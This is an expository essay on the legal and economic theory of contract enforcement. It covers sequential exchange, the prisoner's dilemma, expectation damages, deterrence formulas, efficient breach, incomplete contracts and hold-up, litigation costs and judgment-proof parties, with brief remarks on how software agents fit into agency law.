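# Legal enforcement of contracts as a means of cooperation between people, firms and software agents

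## What enforcing an agreement involves

Courts enforce contracts by holding people and firms liable when they break them, usually by ordering them to pay money to the other side. Enforcement matters most when two strangers want to trade and one of them has to act first. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, gives the example of a buyer who wants a custom desk that is worth $1,000 to the buyer and would cost a seller $700 to make. At a price of $800, the buyer gains $200 and the seller $100. Without a court, they may never trade. If the buyer pays the $800 in advance, the seller can keep the money and make nothing. If the seller builds first, the $700 has already been spent, and a custom desk has little value to anybody else. The buyer can then offer $500, and the seller does better to take it than to keep the desk. A seller who expects this never starts work, and the two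 lose a joint gain of $300.

Most trade works this way. Greif (2000) argues in *The fundamental problem of exchange* that exchange is always sequential: time passes between what one side gives and what it gets back, and meanwhile at least one side can back out. Greif reduces the problem to a game. The first player decides whether to start, and if the first player doesn't, both get nothing. Once the game starts, the second player can perform, which leaves both better off, or renege, which earns the second player even more but leaves the first worse off than before. If the buyer pays for the desk in advance, a seller who delivers it earns $100, while a seller who keeps the money and doesn't deliver has $800 and the buyer has lost $800. The second player will therefore renege, and the first player can foresee this, so the trade never begins.

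A promise on its own does little about this. A seller who plans to vanish can make the same promise as an honest one, and the promise doesn't change the $800 or the $100. Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, wrote that "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after", unless both fear some power that can compel them. Hobbes allowed that some people keep their word out of pride but thought, without offering measurements, that they were too rare to rely on, above all among people pursuing wealth. David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, part of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

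### The prisoner's dilemma

In the desk sale, only the side that acts second can cheat. The problem gets harder when both sides can cheat at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a version with hats: Bill owns a blue cap and would rather have a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would rather have a blue one, and each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Suppose each values the cap they own at 1 and the other's cap at 2, with both caps together worth 3 and no cap worth 0. The payoffs, Bill's first, are then:

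| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the standard payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, where giving is the cooperative choice and keeping is *defection*. If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Bill gets 1 more by keeping in either case, so defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, and he doesn't need to guess what Rose will do or know what she wants. The same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, though a swap would have given them 2 each.

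Even if Bill were certain that Rose would give, his best reply in the swap would still be to keep, for a payoff of 3, so enforcement has to bind both of them. In the desk sale, it is enough to bind the seller, because a buyer who was certain of delivery would gladly pay first.

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each side gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied one such situation, now called the prisoner's dilemma, at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in 1950. The name comes from a story Albert Tucker told to explain it, about two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get off more lightly if both kept quiet. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect every time.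 John Nash replied that this showed nothing about a single play, since a long series with the same partner is a different game.

The single-play result also holds for software agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large language models, the kind of AI system behind most current chatbots, on the game in the table and three other social dilemmas. When the models played once with no added mechanisms, all six defected throughout, regardless of size.

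Flood and Dresher's game was "non-cooperative", a technical term meaning that the players cannot make binding agreements. Contract law makes such agreements possible. If a court would charge either player more than 1 for keeping a cap after promising to hand it over, neither would gain by keeping it.

### The vocabulary

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is a summary of American case law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It defines a *contract* as a promise or set of promises "for the breach of which the law gives a remedy", or whose performance the law in some way treats as a duty. This is a little circular, since it amounts to saying that a contract is whatever the courts will enforce. Shavell instead defines a contract by its content, as a specification of what named parties should do, when, and under what conditions. Under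 that definition, a court, a trade association or an arbitrator could enforce a contract. A *party* is a person or firm that owes duties under the contract and can sue or be sued over them.

Courts enforce only some promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* (2015) sets out the usual requirements in English-speaking countries: one side makes an offer, the other accepts it, and each gives or promises something in return, which lawyers call *consideration*. A promise of a pure gift normally lacks consideration. Courts decide whether a person agreed by asking what their words and conduct would reasonably lead the other side to believe, so private reservations don't count.

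*Breach* is failure to do what the contract requires. A party who made every reasonable effort and still failed is liable. The *remedy* is what the court then orders. Sometimes it is *specific performance*, an order to do what was promised, such as handing over land. More often it is money, and the usual measure is *expectation damages*, which put the victim in the position they would have been in if the contract had been performed. If the buyer paid $800 for the desk, which was worth $1,000, and never received it, a refund of $800 would restore the buyer to the position before the deal. Expectation damages would be $1,000, the value of the desk the buyer should have received.

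A party that breaches a contract may keep whatever remains after paying damages. Suppose the first buyer has not paid yet and a second customer offers $1,500 for the finished desk. The seller can sell to the second customer, pay the first buyer $200 for the lost gain, and keep the rest. The damages depend on the buyer's loss, not on the seller's profit or blame. Economists use *penalty* for any burden the legal system imposes on people for what they did, including damages, fines and prison, while lawyers tend to reserve it for punishment.

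People and firms often do business through intermediaries. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the *agent*, will act on behalf of the other, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. When a purchasing manager orders steel for a manufacturer, the manufacturer is the principal and owes the money.

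A *software agent* is a program that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, for a person or firm. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which used a web browser to order groceries and book flights. Such a program is not an agent in the legal sense. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that both principal and agent must be persons who can hold rights and owe duties, which includes companies and governments but not programs. The common law therefore treats the program as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine, and the user bears the consequences of its malfunctions even when nobody foresaw them. DeMott was writing in about 2006 about programs that acted within limits someone had written into them, and the typewriter comparison fits less well for a program that makes its own plans.

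Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that human agents who misbehave can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents cannot. The threat of a penalty for a software agent's conduct therefore has to be directed at a person or firm. Whether the threat changes the software's behavior depends on what that person or firm does about the software.

### Contract law and the laws against harm

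Parties choose their contractual duties. The desk maker owes the buyer a desk only because the desk maker agreed to supply one. If the desk maker also pours used solvent into a stream and kills a farmer's fish a mile away, the farmer has no claim under contract law, because he never made or accepted an offer. He would need to rely on *tort* law, which lets people sue for wrongs done to them even if they had no dealings with the wrongdoer.

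Liability in the classic torts depends on fault, meaning intent or carelessness, whereas liability for breach of contract doesn't. Tort damages are meant to return the farmer to his position before the solvent arrived, while contract damages are meant to give the buyer the gain he was counting on. Criminal law and regulation are even further from private agreement, because the duties are owed to the state. A prosecutor or an inspector can act without waiting for the farmer to notice the harm to his fish, and a regulator can forbid the dumping before any fish die.

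American courts sometimes enforce a promise that nobody bargained for, if the promisor should have expected someone to rely on it and injustice would otherwise follow. Some scholars see rules like this as evidence that contract law is really a branch of tort law.

Both kinds of law are needed, because cooperation between two parties can be bad for everyone else. Tucker's prisoners cooperate by hiding a crime. Two rival desk makers who agree to keep their prices high face a real prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other, but a court that enforced their agreement would harm their customers. Shavell lists refusing to enforce some properly made contracts among the functions of courts, and assumes that courts weigh the interests of outsiders whom a contract affects.

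### The six steps

The threat of a lawsuit only works if the lawsuit would succeed. Greif lists questions that anyone studying an enforcement system has to answer, including who punishes a breach, how they learn of it, why they bother to punish it, and why offenders don't run away. Enforcing an ordinary contract in court has six requirements.

1. An agreement the law recognises. There has to be an offer, an acceptance and consideration, and a court may still refuse recognition if one side signed under duress.
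2. An identifiable responsible party. The victim must be able to name a person or firm that owes the duty. If an intermediary made the deal, the victim has to know whom the intermediary acted for, which is why Riedl and Desai want software agents in online commerce to disclose their principals.
3. Detection of the breach. A desk that never arrives is obvious. Cheap wood under a good veneer may go unnoticed for years.
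4. Proof. What happened must be *verifiable*, that is, capable of being proved to a court. If payment depends on how hard the seller worked, the contract is unworkable even when both sides know the answer, because either can lie about it and the judge can't tell. Some facts become verifiable at a price, for instance by filming the work.
5. A decision. Courts typically act only when a party brings a case. They then have to settle whether a contract exists, what it means where the wording runs out, whether someone broke it, and what the remedy should be.
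6. Collection. The loser must have assets and be within reach. A party with too few assets to pay what the court orders is *judgment-proof*.

When someone harms a stranger, a general legal duty replaces the agreement in step 1. The other five steps are much the same, except that a prosecutor or regulator sometimes acts in the victim's place.

DeMott recounts a sale in which enforcement failed at steps 2 and 6. CSX Transportation, an American railway company, agreed to sell out-of-service railcars for scrap to a man named Albert Arillotta, who had emailed on behalf of "interstate demolition and recovery express". CSX performed first, letting Arillotta take the cars apart in its yard and haul them away, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. Non-payment can't have been hard to detect or prove. But the firm CSX had invoiced, Interstate Demolition, no longer existed by the time of the suit, so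 CSX sued Recovery Express, a company that had shared its office with Arillotta and given him an email address. In 2006 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the claim because an email address at a company's domain, like a business card with its logo, did not show that Arillotta had authority to buy railcars for the company.

Failure at any one step is enough to lose the case, so small weaknesses add up. If each of the six steps independently had a 90% chance of success, a victim would get through all of them only about 53% of the time. The 90% figure is invented, and in practice the steps are hardly independent, but the calculation is a reason to distrust accounts of enforcement that consider only court decisions.

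The number of lawsuits is not a much better guide to how well courts enforce contracts. Greif compares institutions that enforce contracts to peacetime armies, which are best judged by how little anyone has to use them. If the desk maker believes that all six steps would work, the desk arrives and the buyer has no reason to sue. A place with few contract cases may have excellent courts, or courts so poor that nobody bothers to sue or to trade with strangers.

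Agreements can also hold without a court, through the prospect of future dealings or through technical enforcement. A party who breaks a promise risks what Hume called "the penalty of never being trusted again", and the business it loses may be worth more than what it gains by cheating. With technical enforcement, a program might hold the buyer's $800 from the start and release it on delivery, so that neither side can later change its mind about the money.

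## Economic theory of penalties and damages

The threat of a lawsuit or a fine stops people from cheating only if they expect to lose more by cheating than they gain. The usual way of calculating this goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), an economic analysis of why people break laws and how much a society should spend on stopping them. Becker assumed that people commit an offense when it has a higher *expected utility*, meaning the satisfaction from each possible outcome weighted by its probability, than anything else they could do with their time and money. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

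In the simplest version of the model, someone gains g from an act and has to pay a penalty f with probability p. If they keep the gain either way, their average net gain is g − pf, so the penalty deters them when pf is greater than g. The product pf is the *expected sanction*. Suppose a person can gain 1,000 by cheating, and one cheat in ten has to pay. A penalty of 5,000 is five times the gain, but the expected sanction is only 500, so cheating still yields an average net gain of 500. The penalty has to exceed 10,000 to deter them. If one cheat in two had to pay, a penalty over 2,000 would be enough.

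### Matching the fine to the harm

Sometimes the aim of a penalty is to deter an act only when its harm exceeds its benefit. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) consider a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it to a waste site. Suppose the discharge does 600 of harm. The firm should haul the pollutant if hauling costs 500, but discharge it if hauling costs 1,000. A fine of 600 leads the firm to make the right choice in both cases, provided that it is certain to pay the fine. If the authorities catch only one discharge in ten, the expected fine drops to 60, and the firm will pollute even when hauling costs only 61. To make the expected fine equal the harm h, the fine has to be h/p, where p is the probability of being caught. Here that is 6,000. Polinsky and Shavell trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

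The formula counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which is reasonable when the gain is saved hauling costs but less so when it is stolen goods. Becker concludes that if an act always does more harm than good, and catching and punishing offenders costs nothing, the penalty should be high enough that nobody commits the act.

Catching offenders costs money, however. A fine of 60,000 that one polluter in a hundred has to pay deters as well as a fine of 6,000 that one in ten has to pay, and it requires fewer inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell show that if people care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to fine offenders everything they own and catch very few of them. Many scholars have called this result unrealistic. Juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is enormous, and offenders may work harder at hiding. Offenders also can't pay more than they own,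 so when h/p (the harm divided by the probability of being caught) is more than that, fines alone deter too little.

The fine needed to deter someone also depends on their attitude to risk. People who care only about the average outcome are *risk neutral*, and for them doubling p has the same effect as doubling f. *Risk-averse* people dislike a small chance of a large loss more than its average suggests, so a lower fine will stop them. Suppose a person with savings of 9,000 could gain 1,000 by cheating, with the same one-in-ten chance of having to pay, and that satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth. A fine of about 7,630 would deter this person, while a risk-neutral person would need a fine of 10,000. Polinsky and Shavell add that fines should be lower here because some people offend anyway, and bearing the risk lowers their welfare. The best policy for risk-averse people is therefore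 usually a smaller fine with a higher chance of paying it.

Judges often say that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's model this is true only of people who like risk, since a risk-averse offender is deterred more by a rise in the severity of punishment, f, than by an equal percentage rise in the probability of conviction, p. Whether real offenders respond this way is an empirical question.

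### Damages in the prisoner's dilemma

Becker was writing mainly about offenses that the state prosecutes. When someone breaks a contract, the victim normally knows who did it, and Polinsky and Shavell think this is why the law leaves enforcement to private lawsuits. The payment then goes to the victim, not to the state, but the party deciding whether to cheat faces the same kind of calculation.

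Suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract to swap their caps. Anyone who keeps a cap owes the other side t, and the other side manages to collect with probability q. The average payoffs, Bill's first, become:

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | qt, 3 − qt |
| Bill keeps | 3 − qt, qt | 1, 1 |

If both keep their caps, each owes the other t and the two expected payments cancel out. If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 − qt by keeping, so he should give when qt is more than 1. If Rose keeps, he gets qt by giving and 1 by keeping, so the same condition applies. The same reasoning holds for Rose. When qt is more than 1, giving is therefore the best choice for each of them whatever the other does, and they no longer face a dilemma. They can cooperate without trusting each other as long as both believe the court will enforce the contract.

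The players don't fully control the size of t. Expectation damages would be 2, because a player who gives a cap and receives none ends up with 0 instead of the 2 the contract promised. With t at 2, cooperation is the best choice only if the victim collects more than half the time. A court following the h/p formula would raise t as q fell, but ordinary contract damages compensate for the loss and don't include a multiplier for breaches where the victim collects nothing.

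### Efficient breach

In the cap swap, performance is always worthwhile, so a huge penalty would do no harm because nobody would ever pay it. In most contracts, the cost of performing can change after the parties sign, so performance may stop being worthwhile.

Suppose a seller agrees to make something that is worth 100 to the buyer, at a price of 70 due on delivery. If the seller never delivers, the buyer keeps the 70 but loses something worth 100, so expectation damages are 30. The seller expected a cost of 60, but costs may rise before the work starts. The seller's profit or loss is then:

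| Cost of performing | If the seller performs | If the seller breaches and pays 30 | If the seller breaches and pays 15 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +10 | −30 | −15 |
| 90 | −20 | −30 | −15 |
| 120 | −50 | −30 | −15 |

Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay 70 for goods they value at 100, so full damages are 30. If the goods cost 90 to make, the seller delivers, since losing 20 is better than paying 30 in damages. If they cost 120, the seller breaches, since delivering would lose 50. The seller switches from delivering to breaching at a cost of 100, which is also the value of the goods to the buyer, so the seller delivers whenever the goods are worth more than they cost to make. Economists call the breach at 120 an *efficient breach*. The buyer gains 30, the same as from delivery, and the seller loses 30 instead of 50, so together they are 20 better off than if the seller had delivered.

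If the buyer recovers only half of the damages on average, the seller breaches whenever performance would cost more than 85. At a cost of 90, breaching saves the seller 5 but leaves the buyer with 15 instead of 30, so together they lose the net gain of 10 from performance. Every breach at a cost between 85 and 100 is similarly wasteful.

Damages fall short of full compensation for several reasons, even when the victim wins. *Is Breach of Contract Immoral?* (Shavell, 2005) lists losses that are hard to measure, losses that nobody could reasonably have foreseen when the contract was made, delay, and the cost of suing. The case for efficient breach depends on full compensation, which Shavell thinks is unusual.

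### Damages as a substitute for a longer contract

A buyer may agree to a remedy that lets the seller choose not to perform, because the buyer pays less for such a contract. Shavell gives the example of a homeowner who values having snow cleared from a driveway at $200. Clearing it costs the seller $50 in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth case someone steals the seller's equipment and the cost is $500. If the contract requires clearing even after a theft, at a price of $100, the owner gains $100 and the seller gains $5 on average. If the contract excuses the seller after a theft and the price drops to $70, the owner's average gain rises to $110 and the seller's to $25, so both prefer this contract.

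The parties could write the excuse into the contract, along with others for events such as illness and blocked roads. But drafting costs money. In another of Shavell's examples, two lawyers who each charge $250 an hour spend fifteen minutes on a clause that would save the parties $1,000 if they ever needed it. The clause costs $125, so it is worth writing only if the chance of needing it is above 12.5%. Some excuses wouldn't work even if drafting were free, because a court may be unable to verify the seller's costs.

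Shavell (1980), in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, argued that damages can substitute for the missing clauses. In the sale above, a contract that covered every possibility would require delivery at any cost below 100 and excuse it at any cost above. Damages of 30 lead the seller to behave the same way, though the contract has no terms about costs. The court needs to know only the price and the value to the buyer, because the seller knows the cost and compares it with 100.

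This doesn't work for a duty to pay money. A buyer who owes 70 and runs into financial trouble gets no relief if the damages for not paying are also 70.

Expectation damages can also lead the buyer to spend too much in preparation for delivery. Mahoney (1997), in *Contract Remedies*, a survey of the economic literature, describes a buyer who has ordered a machine for $250. The machine is worth $300 to the buyer, or $375 if the buyer first spends $50 on altering the factory. It costs the seller either $200 or $400 to build, and at $400 the seller will breach. Damages would then be $125 if the buyer has altered the factory and $50 if not, so the alteration leaves the buyer $25 better off whether or not the seller delivers. But the $50 is wasted if no machine arrives, so the alteration raises the two parties' combined expected gain only if the chance of delivery is above two-thirds.

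Courts could instead award *reliance damages*, which cover only what the buyer spent in preparation, but the result would be worse. The seller would owe $50 and would breach if the cost came to $350, although the machine is worth $375. The buyer would still have no reason to limit spending. According to Mahoney, no measure of damages leads both parties to the right decision, but expectation damages do better than reliance damages on breach and no worse on preparation.

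### Orders to perform and agreed damages

Specific performance would force the seller to deliver even at a cost of 120, for a loss of 50. Delivery is worth 30 to the buyer after paying the price, so both would be better off if the seller paid the buyer between 30 and 50 to cancel. If bargaining is easy, then, the seller won't make the goods under either remedy, and the remedy affects only who gets the 20 saved. Mahoney notes that critics such as Daniel Friedmann and Ian Macneil have dismissed much of the theory of damages for this reason, arguing that the choice of remedy should depend mainly on the costs of bargaining.

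Bargaining can fail because the seller has to decide within hours, or because the buyer doubts that the cost is really 120 and holds out for more than 50. An order to perform then wastes 20. Damages carry the opposite risk, because a court that underestimates the goods' value to the buyer will let the seller breach when delivery was worthwhile. American courts reserve orders to perform mainly for things without close substitutes, such as land and works of art. Anthony Kronman defended this pattern in 1978, arguing that courts are most likely to misjudge value when there is no substitute with a price. Alan Schwartz replied a year later that damages are generally too low and that specific performance should be the normal remedy. William Bishop then pointed out that a buyer who could sell a release for more than the goods are worth has a reason to provoke a breach. Mahoney concluded that the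 answer depended on the size of these costs, which nobody had data on.

German law, by contrast, makes specific performance the official remedy. Victims of breach can choose damages instead, and Shavell reports that they usually do. This suggests that the choice of official remedy matters less in practice than the theory implies, although victims may choose money for reasons that have little to do with efficiency, such as not wanting work from a seller who has already let them down.

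The parties can also set the damages themselves in the contract, and these are called *liquidated damages*. If the goods are worth 100 to the buyer for reasons a court would never accept, a clause setting damages at 30 solves the problem. According to Mahoney, American courts enforce such a clause only if the loss was uncertain when the contract was made and the sum is a reasonable estimate of it, not out of proportion to the actual loss. A larger sum is an unenforceable *penalty*.

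Most economists who have written on the rule against penalty clauses find it puzzling, since two informed parties would not normally agree to a clause that left them worse off. Charles Goetz and Robert Scott argued in 1977 that a penalty clause can be a sensible form of insurance. A delivery company knows how often its trucks break down and can maintain them better, so it can insure a customer against lateness more cheaply than an outside insurer could. Agreeing to a heavy penalty is also evidence that the company expects to be on time.

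The best economic argument for the rule against penalties is that a penalty can let a buyer and seller take money from someone outside their contract. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, which Mahoney illustrates with numbers, a buyer has agreed to pay $200 for something that costs the seller $150. A new supplier can make it for $100. Ordinary damages for breaking the first contract would be $50, so the newcomer can win the buyer over at $149. If the contract contains an $80 penalty, the newcomer has to drop the price to $119. The extra $30 goes to the original seller, who can share it with the buyer in advance through a lower contract price. This works only if the newcomer has little competition, though, and Mahoney doubts that it explains a rule covering contracts of every kind.

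The rule against penalties matters most when collection is unreliable. A buyer who expects to collect half the time would want a clause for 60, which would restore the expected sanction to 30 and the breach point to a cost of 100. But 60 is twice the buyer's loss, so a court would probably refuse to enforce it. Bill and Rose would have the same problem if either could collect only a third of the time, because they would need t to be above 3 and the loss is 2. The parties know q better than anyone, but the rule stops them from raising t to make up for a low q, though a higher t wouldn't help against someone who can't pay.

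### Whether a promise is more than an option to pay

Many people think that a seller who breaks a contract and pays damages has still done something wrong. The legal scholar Charles Fried wrote in *Contract as Promise* (1981) that a "contract must be kept because a promise must be kept". Shiffrin develops this objection in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007). Under the Restatement's definition a contract is a promise, yet courts usually order payment when morality would require performance, and they don't punish deliberate breach. They also expect the victim to look for a replacement, which in ordinary life would be the job of the person who broke the promise.

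One answer, which goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, is that the seller only promised to deliver or pay. Shiffrin disagrees, arguing that someone who says "I promise, unless something better comes along, and then you can have the market value" has announced an intention and accepted a liability, but hasn't made a promise. She also argues that the parties can't make breaking a promise acceptable by agreeing in advance that it won't be wrong, just as a victim's forgiveness doesn't mean that no wrong was done.

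Shiffrin grants, for the sake of argument, that allowing breach makes people richer, but objects to using this as the reason for the rule. A person who believes that breaking promises is wrong can't also endorse a law designed to make people break them more often. Shiffrin has less trouble with other reasons for preferring damages, such as the expense and unpleasantness of having a court supervise an unwilling worker. So the objection could rule out the economists' justification for damages while leaving the remedy itself largely unchanged.

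Shavell replies that a seller who breaches when delivery would cost 120 hasn't broken the promise that matters. The parties never discussed what would happen at that cost, and if they had, they would have excused the seller, for the same reason that the driveway owner would excuse a seller whose equipment was stolen. If damages are complete, anyone can infer this from the breach, because the seller would not have chosen to pay 30 unless delivery cost more than it was worth.

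Shavell also asked 41 people to rate a kitchen renovator's decision to break a contract after costs rose sharply, on a scale from 1 (definitely unethical) to 5 (definitely ethical). The average rating was 2.41 when respondents had no further information. It rose to 3.0 when they were told that the two sides would have agreed to cancel in such a case, and fell to 1.56 when they were told that the two sides would have kept the contract in force. It was 3.56 when the renovator compensated the homeowner in full. The sample is tiny, and respondents were told facts that the parties to a real dispute would argue about. Still, the answers don't fit the idea that people regard every breach as wrong.

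Shiffrin questions whether we can infer what people promised from what they would have agreed to, and doubts that they would always have made the most profitable bargain. In *Could Breach of Contract Be Immoral?* (2009), Shiffrin added that citizens of a democracy help make its laws, and so can't treat the reasons behind those laws as no concern of theirs. Shavell (2009) answered in *Why Breach of Contract May Not Be Immoral* that if the parties didn't have in mind the event that led to a breach, it is generally a mistake to treat the breach as violating a promise about that event.

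The two sides disagree less about actual breaches than they appear to. Shavell's defense of breach covers sellers who fully compensate the buyer, and he expects most damages to fall short of that. His defense is also weaker for sales of things that already exist, such as a painting, where the parties would have had no strong reason to excuse the seller from delivering. Suppose delivery would cost the seller 90 and is worth 100 to the buyer, and damages will average 15. A seller who knows this and breaches acts immorally by Shavell's own definition. He thinks guilt is useful in such cases because it can prevent some of the wasteful breaches that inadequate damages allow.

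## Theory of where legal enforcement fails

The calculations above represent the chance of collecting damages as a single number, q, which falls if any step in enforcement is unreliable. Higher damages can make up for some unreliable steps but not for others.

### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

No contract covers everything that might happen. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, describe a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The contract doesn't cover a second print run, which the publisher later learns would be profitable. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more, and can charge accordingly. Grossman and Hart define ownership as having the *residual rights of control*, which are the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open.

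Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of an event, or because describing it would have cost too much. Others exist because a term would be useless in court. A fact can be *observable*, meaning that both parties know it, without being *verifiable*, meaning that a court can establish it. Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit Grossman and Hart with first drawing this distinction.

Grossman and Hart also describe a power plant built next to a coal mine. Coal can contain too many impurities to deal with in a contract. Once the plant is running, it becomes clear which one matters, perhaps ash, and the two firms can easily bargain over it. The problem is the investment the plant makes before then. Suppose it can spend 60 on a boiler that is designed for this mine's coal and useless with any other. The boiler will add 100 to the two firms' joint earnings if the mine later supplies clean coal.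 By the time they bargain, the plant has already spent the 60. If they split the 100 equally, the plant gets back only 50, so it loses 10 on an investment that produced a joint gain of 40. A plant owner who foresees this won't buy the boiler. Economists call this problem *hold-up*.

In Grossman and Hart's model, the firms always end up agreeing on the right coal, so all of the loss comes from poor investments made beforehand. Buying the mine reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. A plant that owns the mine can order the miners to dig where there is little ash, so it keeps the full 100 and buys the boiler. But the mine's manager no longer controls the mine, and so has less reason to work on improving it. A merger therefore works best when the decisions left open by the contract matter a lot to one firm and very little to the other.

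Hold-up can occur even without surprises. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore studied a buyer and a seller who know what they will trade but not what it will cost the seller or be worth to the buyer. A court can see whether the goods changed hands and what the buyer paid, but if the sale falls through, the court can't tell which side blocked it. Either side can therefore threaten to block the sale to reopen the price, so both generally invest too little.

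### Whether a cleverer contract would help

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, pointed out a tension in this theory. A plant owner who decides against the boiler must have forecast what the later bargain would pay. But people who can forecast their payoffs can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Suppose a buyer will need something worth 100, and neither side can yet describe it. The contract can let the seller describe a good when the time comes, and let the buyer either accept it for 100 or reject it and pay nothing. The seller earns nothing by offering the wrong good, and so offers the right one. The two can share the gain through an advance payment.

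That contract works only if they know the value from the start. If they learn it later and can't prove it in court, Maskin and Tirole use a more elaborate procedure to make them tell the truth. Suppose the buyer values the goods at 100 but claims to value them at 60. If the seller challenges this claim, the buyer must pay the seller a large penalty and then choose between the goods and 61 in cash. Someone who really valued the goods at 60 would take the cash, so taking the goods shows that the buyer lied. If the buyer takes the cash, the challenge fails and the seller must pay twice the penalty to an outsider. Since lying and false challenges both lose money, the buyer tells the truth, the seller doesn't challenge, and nobody pays a penalty. The court needs to know only what each side announced and chose.

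In practice, American courts would probably refuse to enforce such penalties, for the reasons given above. The parties might also renegotiate. In the simpler contract, the buyer could reject the right good and then offer 50 for it, and a seller with no other customer would accept. Maskin and Tirole replied that fully rational parties could in principle commit not to renegotiate, and that their result holds even with renegotiation if both sides are at least slightly risk averse. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answered with a model meant to make the theory rigorous. Maskin and Tirole list that model among the cases where the parties can do no better than to have no contract.

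A later result was more damaging to the truth-telling procedures, which assume that each side knows the true value, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, showed that arbitrarily small departures from this assumption can make the procedures fail. A seller who is almost sure that the goods are worth 100 may take the buyer's claim of 60 as evidence that they aren't and be afraid to challenge it. Aghion and colleagues add that outside options can help when the two sides know different things. They also note that owning an asset can provide such an option, which connects the result to Grossman and Hart's work on ownership.

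Maskin and Tirole were right that the difficulty of describing future events doesn't by itself explain why contracts are incomplete. But they accept that this difficulty matters in practice, and their procedure is demanding for the people who use it.

Adding detail to a contract can do harm. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024) consider a clause that specifies what should happen if a particular event occurs. The parties then have less to argue about in that event, but the clause also gives them a point of comparison in every other situation. If they draw different conclusions from it, they will find it harder to agree and may be better off without the clause.

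### Suits that cost more than they recover

The more ambitious contracts that economists propose depend on what Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, calls a "perfectly functioning and costless system of enforcement", but real lawsuits are expensive. In the sale above, with a price of 70 and full damages of 30, a buyer with an 80% chance of winning would recover 24 on average, so the buyer won't sue if the suit would cost 40.

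A seller who knows the buyer will not sue faces an expected sanction of 0 instead of 24, and will deliver only if the goods cost less than 70 to make. If they cost between 70 and 100, the seller breaches even though the goods are worth more to the buyer than they cost to make. With the same odds and legal costs, suing is worthwhile only for a loss above 50, so a firm could take 45 from each of a thousand customers and none would have reason to sue alone.

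Whether a buyer sues also depends on who pays the legal fees. American courts usually leave each side to pay its own lawyers, while English courts usually order the loser to pay most of the winner's costs. Suppose the seller would also spend 40, and the loser pays everything. The buyer then has an 80% chance of gaining 30 and a 20% chance of losing 80, for an average gain of 8, so a risk-neutral buyer will sue. With a 70% chance of winning, the buyer would lose 3 on average. Making the loser pay therefore helps people with small but strong claims, though a risk-averse buyer may still be unwilling to risk 80 to recover 30.

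### Parties who cannot pay

A cheat who owns 4,000 and has a 10% chance of having to pay faces an expected sanction of at most 400, whether the court orders payment of 5,000 or 5 million. That won't deter a cheat who can gain 1,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how limited assets affect people who might cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability exactly like one that causes $30,000. They take too little care, and they take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

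The problem is less severe when people are liable only if they were careless. Suppose a firm with assets of 4,000 has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does 20,000 of harm, and can halve that chance by spending 300 on precautions. The precautions prevent 1,000 of harm on average, far more than they cost. If the firm is liable for every accident, they reduce its expected payment only from 400 to about 200, so it won't buy them. If it is liable only when careless, they reduce the payment from 400 to nothing, so it will. Contract law is closer to the first rule because a party who tried hard and failed is still liable. A shortage of assets should therefore be a particular problem for contracts.

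Insurance could fill the gap, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. Shavell finds that this leads people to take proper care if insurers can observe their precautions and charge accordingly. If insurers can't, compulsory insurance may make people less careful. An electric company with $200 million in assets and a compulsory policy for $1 billion may spend less on safety inspections than it would if its own $200 million were at risk.

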